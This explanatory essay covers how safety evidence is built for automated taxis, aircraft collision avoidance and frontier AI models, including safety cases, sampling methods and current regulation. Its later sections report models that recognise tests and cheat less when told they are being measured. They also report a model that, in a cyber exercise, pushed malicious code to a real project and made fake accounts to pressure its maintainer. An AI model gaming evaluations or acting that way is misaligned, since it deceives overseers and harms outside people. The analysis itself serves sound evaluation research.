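The ACAS Xu proof is correct, but it provides little evidence about whether aircraft will collide. In the cases it covers, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. If they are at the same height, no turn could prevent a collision. The proof shows that the network does not classify the situation as clear just before a collision. It would be more useful to prove that the network orders a turn early enough and that following its successive instructions keeps the aircraft apart. That would also require a model of how both aircraft move.

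The proof also assumes that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly and that the network's numbers are exact, although the aircraft's computer rounds them. Engineers can allow for sensor errors and rounding by proving the property with a margin for error.

Safety properties are harder to prove for networks that use camera images. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define "straight ahead and approaching", but no such definition exists for a pedestrian in a camera image. Engineers can instead prove that changing every pixel of one photograph by up to 1% does not change the network's answer. But if the network missed the pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof shows only that it will also miss the pedestrian after any such change.

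The taxi company could get more from a proof about the software that plans the taxi's movements. It might prove that the taxi never drives too fast to stop within the distance its sensors report as clear. That would rule out a class of planning mistakes, though the taxi could still hit someone its sensors had missed.

### RoMA: sampling instead of proof

Statistical methods can handle networks that are too large to verify by mathematical proof. RoMA, the sampling method that Levy and Perl propose for regulators, estimates how likely a small random change to an input is to make a network give a wrong answer. It needs no access to the network's internal workings.

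A tester might start with a photograph in which the taxi's network correctly sees a pedestrian. RoMA makes many randomly altered copies, for example with glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, it applies a Box-Cox transformation, a standard formula for bringing data closer to a normal distribution. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the chance that a wrong answer's confidence exceeds a chosen limit.

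Suppose the tester makes 1,000 copies, and the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.10 across them, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the network makes a mistake when this score exceeds 0.50, the threshold is five standard deviations above the average. Assuming a normal distribution, the tester can estimate the chance of a mistake at about 3 in 10 million without having seen any failures.

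The result depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve's far tail, where there are no data. If the scores instead followed a curve with slightly heavier tails (a t distribution with 20 degrees of freedom), the chance of a mistake would be about 65 times higher. With only 1,000 samples, a normality test would often miss the difference, because its result depends mostly on the middle of the curve.

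Levy and Perl accept that RoMA's formal guarantee fails if the scores are not normally distributed, as often happens when testers add typing errors to a language model's input. They argue that its estimates can still be accurate. In one comparison, RoMA estimated that 94.44% of altered inputs would cause no error, and the true figure was 94.61%. On the ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

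These comparisons are good evidence that RoMA works for failures that happen about 5% of the time, but a tester could measure such failures by counting them. The comparisons don't show that RoMA works for very rare failures. An error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as the one-in-a-billion limit that Levy and Perl want to check.

If the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest changing the kind of perturbation until they are, for instance by replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. This makes the mathematics valid again, but the certificate then covers word substitutions that users may never make and no longer covers their actual typing errors.

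An extension called gRoMA assesses a whole category, such as pedestrians, by averaging the results over many images, but it includes only images that the network originally classified correctly. Even a perfect estimate would therefore leave out the most important failures. If the taxi's network misses 2% of pedestrians in ordinary photographs but is almost perfectly stable on the rest, gRoMA will still give it an excellent score.

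Random changes to an image also differ from the variation a taxi encounters on the street, where a pedestrian may be in a wheelchair or carrying a mattress. A network could pass the test on every photograph of a person standing up and still fail to recognise someone lying in the road, because adding glare or sensor noise to a photograph does not change the person's posture.

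## The safety case: joining evidence into an argument

The taxi company may have driving records, simulations, fault trees and training records, all with gaps. It uses a safety case to explain why they are enough when taken together. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), which proposes an approval process for low-speed automated vehicles, lists what a manufacturer should submit: a description of the vehicles and their operation, safety analyses, test results and evidence of good safety management. It also requires a "safety argument", a structured explanation of why these items together support the claim that the vehicle is safe enough. Without this argument, the regulator has to guess how the items fit together.

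Safety arguments for cars have to cover more than they once did. In 2019 MISRA, a British motor industry group, published guidelines for arguing that a car is safe when its electronics malfunction. In 2020 it extended them to hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system misreading a scene. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) considers vehicles with high or full automation.

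### A small case for the taxis

A safety case usually has a top claim, which the company breaks into smaller claims until it can support each one with evidence. The taxi company's top claim is that release 4.2 has at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles in its approved operating conditions. It could divide that allowance among three sub-claims:

| Fatal crashes per 100 million miles | Evidence | Assumption most likely to be false |
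|---|---|---|
| At most 0.6 in situations the company has identified | Rare-event sampling in simulation, checked on a track | The simulated cameras miss the same pedestrians as the real ones |
| At most 0.3 in situations it has not identified | The fleet's log of unusual encounters | The taxis log every unusual encounter |
| At most 0.1 from broken equipment or mistakes by staff | Fault trees, inspections and failure data for parts | The failures in the fault trees are independent |

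The three allowances add up to 1.0, so the sub-claims imply the top claim if every fatal crash belongs to one of the three groups. A crash caused by a hacker would belong to none of them, so the company must add a fourth sub-claim or state that the case excludes deliberate attacks. Writing the argument out makes such a gap easier to see.

Each sub-claim also needs its own argument. If the estimate from the log is about five encounters of new types per 100 million miles, at most 6% of them can be fatal (0.3/5) for the second sub-claim to hold. The assumption about the log is probably the weakest of the three.

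### Raising and answering a doubt

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step in an argument a defeater, a term they borrowed from the philosopher John Pollock. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, some show that the evidence is wrong, and others show that the evidence, even if correct, does not support the claim.

Suppose a reviewer objects to the second sub-claim because a taxi that fails to detect a person lying in the road will also fail to log the encounter. The log then no longer supports the sub-claim, even if every entry is correct. To answer the objection, the company puts its own cameras at 50 junctions for three months. The cameras record 400 unusual encounters involving its taxis, and the taxis' logs contain 392 of them.

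Logging 98% of unusual encounters is not good enough. At one such encounter per 1,000 miles, the fleet would fail to log about 2,000 in every 100 million miles, and these may be the ones in which the taxi detected nothing. If one in 1,000 of these unlogged encounters were fatal, there would be two fatal crashes, twice the number allowed for the entire safety case.

The engineers examine the eight missing encounters. If a taxi detected the hazard each time but its software classed the event as ordinary, they can correct the logging rule and check again. If a taxi failed to detect a person on the ground, the defeater remains, and the company has to fix the fault, narrow its claim or withdraw it. The safety case should record both the doubt and the answer so that later reviewers can judge them.

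### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules that require a safety case for automated driving systems. It voted twice on identical rules because two overlapping groups of countries belong to separate agreements. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted on UN Regulation No. 185, all in favor. A manufacturer whose vehicle is approved in one of these countries can sell it in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

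UN officials expect Regulation No. 185 to take effect in January 2027, unless at least 13 of the 62 parties object. The global regulation does not change national law by itself. Each country decides how much of it to adopt and must explain in writing if it finds it cannot adopt it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that China told the forum its national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

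Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the main requirements for manufacturers:

- an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life
- credible tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads
- a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is in use
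- equipment in the vehicle that records safety data.

The rules require the system to be free from unreasonable risk, to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, and not to cause a collision through its driving. They set no numerical threshold for any of this, as Sidley pointed out about the draft rules. Draft guidance, which the UN forum may adopt in March 2027, asks manufacturers to explain how they define a competent and careful driver and does not presume any one approach is better, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One company could compare its cars with a model of a human driver, and another could assess how its cars behave.

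This flexibility lets a manufacturer choose the evidence that suits its system, but two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer could then get approval from the more lenient authority and sell the car in the stricter authority's country.

Governments have already found problems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British paper that lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no assessment instructions, and assessment instructions that match no requirement. Another paper, from Japan, concerns end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model both perceives the street and decides how to drive. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of a crash. A safety case for an end-to-end system is also harder to divide up, because a company can't easily make separate claims about detecting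 a pedestrian and planning a path around one.

A third paper, from Britain and its vehicle approval agency, considers approving the driving system separately from the car. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model, but a supplier might withhold information that the carmaker needs for its own argument. A follow-up group will hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

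### Why American standards have to be objective

The United States voted for the global regulation but can't copy it directly into its vehicle standards. By law, a federal standard must meet the need for safety, be practicable and be stated in objective terms. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court explained that "objective" means a test repeated under identical conditions must give identical results, measured by instruments instead of people's opinions. The court found that a standard for airbags and similar devices failed this condition because it did not specify the crash-test dummy precisely enough.

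Unlike a limit on stopping distance, a requirement for a convincing argument can't meet the condition. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, told NHTSA that a safety case requirement is a duty to produce documents and would fit better in a separate regulation. It also objected that there is no agreed measure of a competent and careful driver, and that a duty to consider all "reasonably foreseeable" situations could require endless testing. The Alliance still supported the vote.

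On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was starting to write performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to become one or more federal standards. This is difficult because an objective test is easy to prepare for. If NHTSA published 20 layouts in which a car must brake for a dummy, a developer could train its software on all 20. A pass would then be weak evidence that the car would brake for a real pedestrian in a different place. NHTSA could choose layouts at random from a published range, but the range would still have to be narrow enough to define.

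A regulator could use both safety cases and objective tests, since a safety case can cover hazards that no standard test includes, and an objective test doesn't depend on whether an assessor finds an argument persuasive. NHTSA is considering a chapter on safety cases in its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments on the guidance until the end of July 2027.

### UL 4600, AMLAS and the nuclear regulators

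UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It lists many hazards and mistakes for the company to consider but sets no maximum crash rate. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show when a claim in the case is no longer true. One indicator for the taxi company could be the share of encounters at its 50 junctions that the taxis failed to log.

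Good indicators are hard to find. The European Commission tested two on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The better one, distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms based on this measure would be false.

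The University of York's AMLAS guidance (2021) deals with the machine learning component inside a larger system. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment, and each stage has a template argument. A template can help a team notice that it has no evidence about mislabelled images, for example, but a team can also complete every template with weak evidence.

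In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly recommend starting from existing nuclear engineering principles, because standards for AI in nuclear plants are not yet available. How much assurance an AI system needs depends on how autonomous it is and what would happen if it failed. Since nobody can reliably calculate how often an AI component will fail, the regulators want designers to plan for its failure and use conventional safeguards to limit the consequences.

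Suppose an AI system recommends when to adjust a reactor's cooling pumps. If a separate, conventional system will shut the reactor down whenever the temperature gets too high, the operator does not need to prove that every recommendation is right. The main claim in the safety case is then about the shutdown system, which engineers can test thousands of times.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

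According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise to document a conclusion they had already reached. When BAE presented its work as complete in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not give its customer those figures. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

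The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The fleet did not get permanent refuelling equipment until 1989, so its earlier flights provided no evidence about the hazards of that equipment.

The Nimrod safety case had a list of hazards, a structured argument and an independent adviser but was still badly prepared, so these features are not enough to make a safety case adequate. One bad example doesn't prove that the method itself is bad.

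Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that making a safety case encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated the bias in 1960. He told 29 students that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but many students guessed something narrower, such as going up in twos, and mostly proposed sets that fitted their guess. Only six found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

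Professional engineers may be better at finding faults than students with a number puzzle, but a company's engineers also have a product to launch.

### Do reviewers notice bad arguments?

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three real safety arguments and found fallacious reasoning. This shows that people can miss flaws when they check their own safety arguments. It does not show how often reviewers miss them, and few experiments have tested reviewers of safety cases directly.

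Medical journals offer a rough comparison. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent papers containing nine deliberate major errors to 607 reviewers. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine, and training helped only slightly. A safety assessor has more time than an unpaid journal reviewer and can question the company, but has far more to read.

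If each reviewer found 30% of the flaws independently, three reviewers would together find about 66% (1 − 0.7³), and finding 95% would take nine. Real reviewers would probably find fewer, because some flaws are hard for everyone to spot.

Independent review is useful only if the reviewers are competent and read the case. The draft global regulation required an independent review, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that it did not specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE, but its review did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod. An employee with the time to read everything and the authority to stop a launch might do better, though an outsider has less to fear from the company's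 managers.

The Alliance also doubts that any government has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft required. The Alliance has an interest in lighter regulation, but a government that lacks the expertise may rely on the company's account.

### Searching for defeaters

A company can reduce confirmation bias by asking a second team to show that the taxis are unsafe. It can also test its reviewers by planting known flaws in a copy of the safety case, as engineers can plant faults in software. Language models might also help find defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) reported that a model found both known and new ones for two systems, though somebody still had to judge which suggestions mattered.

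Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made this search part of Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020). Each step in the argument must, as far as possible, be deductive, meaning that its conclusion has to be true if its premises are. Any doubt then concerns a stated premise, where a reviewer can find it. The people writing the case look for defeaters, record their answers and judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. They should stop only when they can think of no credible new information that would change the decision.

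Assurance 2.0 also involves checking whether each piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. For example, a million miles without a fatal crash is only 1.04 times as likely for a fleet with the claimed fatal crash rate as for one with five times that rate, so it is very weak evidence for the claim, however prominently it appears in the safety case. The team behind the Nimrod safety case could have asked how likely 30 years of service would have been if the aircraft did have a serious fire hazard.

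Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with reasoning and worked examples, but not with experiments showing that it catches more errors. Its stopping rule also depends on the team imagining what could go wrong, so a team that has never thought about people lying in the road may sincerely believe that no important doubts remain.

Companies also have a legal reason not to write down their doubts. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that people suing an American carmaker could demand its safety case, and asked for legal protection so that courts would not treat internal safety analyses as admissions. If the taxi company records a doubt about detecting people on the ground, and a taxi later kills one, the victim's lawyers will want that record. Legal protection would encourage honesty, but it could also hide evidence that the company knew about a danger and did nothing.

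### Can anyone calculate confidence in the whole case?

Some researchers want to give a safety case a single confidence score. An assessor assigns a number to each piece of evidence and each step of the argument, and a formula combines them. Many of the formulas use Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related claims, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which measures separately how much the assessor doesn't know.

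Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, examined 12 such proposals in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). The proposers had mostly supported their techniques with examples in which the answer looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every technique could produce an implausible answer.

A weighted average can give a false claim a high confidence score. Suppose a company claims in its safety case that it has controlled ten hazards. The assessor is 99% confident about each of nine hazards and knows that the company has done nothing about the tenth. With equal weights, the average confidence is 89%, even though the claim is false. Increasing the number of well-controlled hazards to 99 would raise the average to 98% without making the uncontrolled hazard any safer.

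Defenders of a technique can reply that a competent assessor would notice such a result and choose better settings. But the technique then depends on the assessor's judgement, and an assessor who didn't notice would trust a misleading score. A plausible example is therefore not enough to validate a calculation, though neither problem means that every calculation is wrong.

A cautious calculation is possible when the argument is deductive. The doubt about the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises:

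confidence in the top claim ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about the premises)

If the assessor is 95% sure of each of the taxi company's three sub-claims, and certain that they cover every fatal crash, the top claim has a probability of at least 85%, even if the doubts are related. But this minimum quickly becomes useless in a large case. With 100 premises, each 99% certain, it is zero.

Even a trustworthy score would leave out how bad things could be if the argument is wrong, a problem that Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright analysed in *Confidence: Its Role in Dependability Cases for Risk Assessment* (2007). Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the taxis have at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, but thinks that the rate could otherwise be as high as 100. The expected rate could then be almost six times the limit:

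0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 per 100 million miles

Raising the assessor's confidence from 95% to 96% would reduce this only to about 5.0. Showing that the rate would be at most 10 even if the argument failed would reduce it to 1.45, and the company would need far fewer miles to show that than to prove the original claim.

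## General-purpose models and failures that have never happened

An assessor who doubts the taxi company's argument can still put a rough ceiling on its fatal crash rate, because people have counted road deaths for decades. Nobody can do the same for the worst harms that general-purpose AI models might cause. Developers train these models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do many different tasks. A model might help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or it might act against the instructions of the people running it. No model is known to have caused a catastrophe in any of these ways, so assessors have no accident record from which to estimate a rate.

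*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety claim for a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable. In its example, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the 3/t rule, it would take 30 million years without such an event to support the claim from experience alone.

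### Why ordinary test results carry over badly

A taxi company can list the streets and weather its safety claim covers, but people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying this beforehand. New tools, further training or a different prompt can change its abilities again. A business that builds a product on another company's model may not control which version it uses.

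There is also no human benchmark for helping to cause a catastrophe. Researchers can compare novices who use the model with novices who use only a search engine to measure how much the model helps. But if the model raises a novice's chance of making a working weapon from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the total risk still depends on how many people try, which no test of the model can measure.

Some users also search for failures, so a random sample of ordinary use is a poor guide. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave one answer to each. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An attacker who finds a wording that works can also publish it, so the rate of harmful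 answers can jump overnight even though the model has not changed.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to cut pollution only when their software detected a laboratory test. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it. Researchers look for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or by checking whether its behaviour changes when the prompt mentions a test.

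*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, on long tasks in which they met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test did not change the results significantly. Telling it what the test measured did change them, and correct and false descriptions moved them substantially in opposite directions.

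*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which models could complete a task by cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative and comes from one task. It may not conflict with OpenAI's result, because the added sentence mentions both the test and what it measures.

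OpenAI's tests made its models look worse than they were in real use, while a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would make it look better than it is. A regulator therefore can't correct for both errors by adding a fixed safety margin to every result.

Counting how often models mention a test will also miss some cases. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 model recognised tests at a significant rate and did not always mention this. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that test recognition in Chinese models had risen within months from almost nothing to near American levels.

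Improvement can be hard to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a cyberattack exercise with internet access. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs more often described it as a test, so the models may have become safer or only better at recognising the exercise.

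Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 tests, which would normally put its failure rate below 3 in 10,000. If it recognised 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it recognises one, only the other 1,000 provide evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000. If it recognised all 10,000, the tests provide no evidence about real use.

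### Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A developer can avoid estimating the chance of a catastrophe by showing that the model could not cause one even if someone tried to use it to do so. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. Experts first decide which abilities would make a catastrophe possible, such as guiding a novice through every step of making a dangerous virus. The developer then tests the model for each one. In their sketch, the developer also allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer needs a new safety case.

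This argument lets testers look for an ability directly, without waiting for a rare event. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below 1% under those conditions. But other testers might get better results with better prompts or tools, and a model that recognises the test might perform below its real ability. The argument also depends on the experts having listed every dangerous ability.

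An inability argument also stops working as models improve. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said that Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released. A company can hardly argue that its model is unable to carry out cyberattacks once the model is good at them. Citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cyber tests, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", though these labels don't show the size of the change.

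Testing for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers would have it. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. These changes make testing safer, but a model may more easily recognise a closed imitation of the internet, and tests that use one may understate what the model could do with the real internet.

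### Safeguards under expert attack

If the model does have a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using that ability. The safeguards may include training the model to refuse, blocking dangerous answers with filters, and monitoring for suspicious use. The main evidence comes from experts paid to try to get past them.

Suppose 20 experts each spend 100 hours attacking the safeguards without success. If every hour were equally likely to succeed, the 3/t rule would put the success rate below about one per 670 hours. One attacker working for a weekend would then be unlikely to succeed. But if hostile users spent 10,000 hours on the model after release, there could be 15 successes. The real number could be higher, because attackers learn from each other and the most skilled may not have been among the 20 experts.

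The company therefore also needs evidence about what happens after an attack succeeds. One successful attack may do little harm if monitoring detects it within an hour and the company can block it for everybody, but thousands of people could copy it if nobody notices for a month. Monitoring can also catch a model misbehaving in real use, where there is no artificial test for it to recognise, but only if the people or software checking its work can tell that something is wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring during training and use with fixed tests and audits that deliberately try to expose bad behaviour.

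All this evidence assumes that people can use the model only through the company's service. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that define it, can run it without filters and retrain it to stop refusing. The safeguard argument therefore also needs evidence that nobody can steal the weights. The argument is very hard to make if the developer publishes the weights.

### Forecasting the worst response

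A model may refuse all 1,000 requests in a test even though a few of them had a small chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use those chances to forecast how the model will behave when it receives many more requests.

They first estimate the chance, p, that each test request produces the harmful behaviour. They can do this by collecting many answers to the same request or, much more cheaply, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. They then convert each chance into a score:

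score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. For the ten requests with the highest scores, the researchers plot the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high against the score itself. Extreme value theory, which analysts also use to extrapolate from near misses to crashes, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line. The researchers fit the line and extend it to larger numbers of requests. In terms of the original probabilities, this means that for the worst of n requests:

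−ln p ≈ C × n^(−k)

The fitted line supplies C and k. Suppose the worst request has a 10^-8 chance of a harmful answer in a sample of 100, and a 10^-4 chance in a sample of 1,000. The exponent has halved, and the formula implies that it will halve again with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
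| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 3 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer, but the forecast would be that wide use is likely to produce one.

Jones and colleagues tested the tail method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

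These are good results for such a small sample, but they do not confirm forecasts for millions of requests. The researchers checked their forecasts of the worst request only for sets of up to 90,000, and call anything beyond that extrapolation. Using a straight line amounts to setting the shape ξ in the near-miss formula to zero, and a tail with another shape could give a very different forecast. Most tests also measured the probability of one specific answer or keyword, so they can miss other ways of giving the same dangerous information.

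The method also assumes future requests will resemble the test requests, just as a count of failure-free miles assumes future roads will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after each refusal. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by a factor of 100 or more.

Angell and colleagues estimate the individual probabilities by importance sampling, using answers from a version of the model whose internal activity they have altered so that it produces harmful answers more often. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. As with simulated traffic, the estimate can be too low if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does.

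Both methods deal with short answers that a computer can classify as harmful. They suit a request for a recipe much better than a task that a model works on for days, in which each step might look harmless and the harm would come from the whole sequence.

### What the rules require in December 2026

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that these larger developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and can be fined up to $1 million each time they break it. The law defines a catastrophe roughly as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. It sets no acceptable probability for a catastrophe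 and no standard of evidence, so a developer largely has to meet a standard it sets itself.

SB 53 also requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as an incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke deception. New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days.

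The EU Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply with the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It comes closer to a standard of evidence because it covers how developers should produce their test results. Evaluators should have enough computing power, staff and time (at least 20 working days before release), as well as suitable access to the model, sometimes including a version without most of its safeguards. Developers must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. But the Code leaves each company to define and justify the level of risk it will accept, and does not require a particular level of confidence. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

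Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

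OpenAI has begun letting outsiders check its evidence. In November it signed agreements with four assessors and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. One assessor, the research group Transluce, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). This could help show whether the tests measure what OpenAI needs them to measure, which an audit of paperwork would not.

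Congress is considering three main proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so the developer would bear the burden of proof, as in aviation. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. Under all three, the standard of evidence would depend heavily on which evaluations the regulator chose.

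### Borrowing the safety case

Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case suits frontier models because regulators don't yet know which precautions to require, and a fixed rule could soon be out of date. A safety case would let the developer choose the methods, and the developer usually knows more about the model than the regulator does. There are also few enough developers for a regulator to review each case closely. They accept that reviews would be subjective and expensive, and that there is little direct evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

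Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support using safety cases for frontier AI but object to how AI researchers have applied them. In older industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a product's life to find and remove hazards. Most published work on frontier models is instead about whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in tests, without considering how engineers designed it. If AI developers use the term "safety case" without the methods behind it, the record of older industries is no reason to trust the result.

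Under one proposal, developers would keep a log of hazards and record what they did about each one at every stage. For biological weapons, a developer might consider the information in the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add other safeguards. A named person would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Some developers already collect part of this evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, covers monitoring during training, experience with earlier models, and abilities such as keeping secrets.

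The criticism is persuasive about hazards that developers could have removed earlier, but better records would not provide the missing failure rate. Software built under aviation's standard has been in service for decades. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier models, so an assessor can't say how often a carefully trained one goes badly wrong. Feakins and colleagues also suggest reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, but they note that the possible harm from an existential catastrophe could appear infinite. Almost no precaution would then be grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a developer could not use the test to decide when to stop adding precautions.

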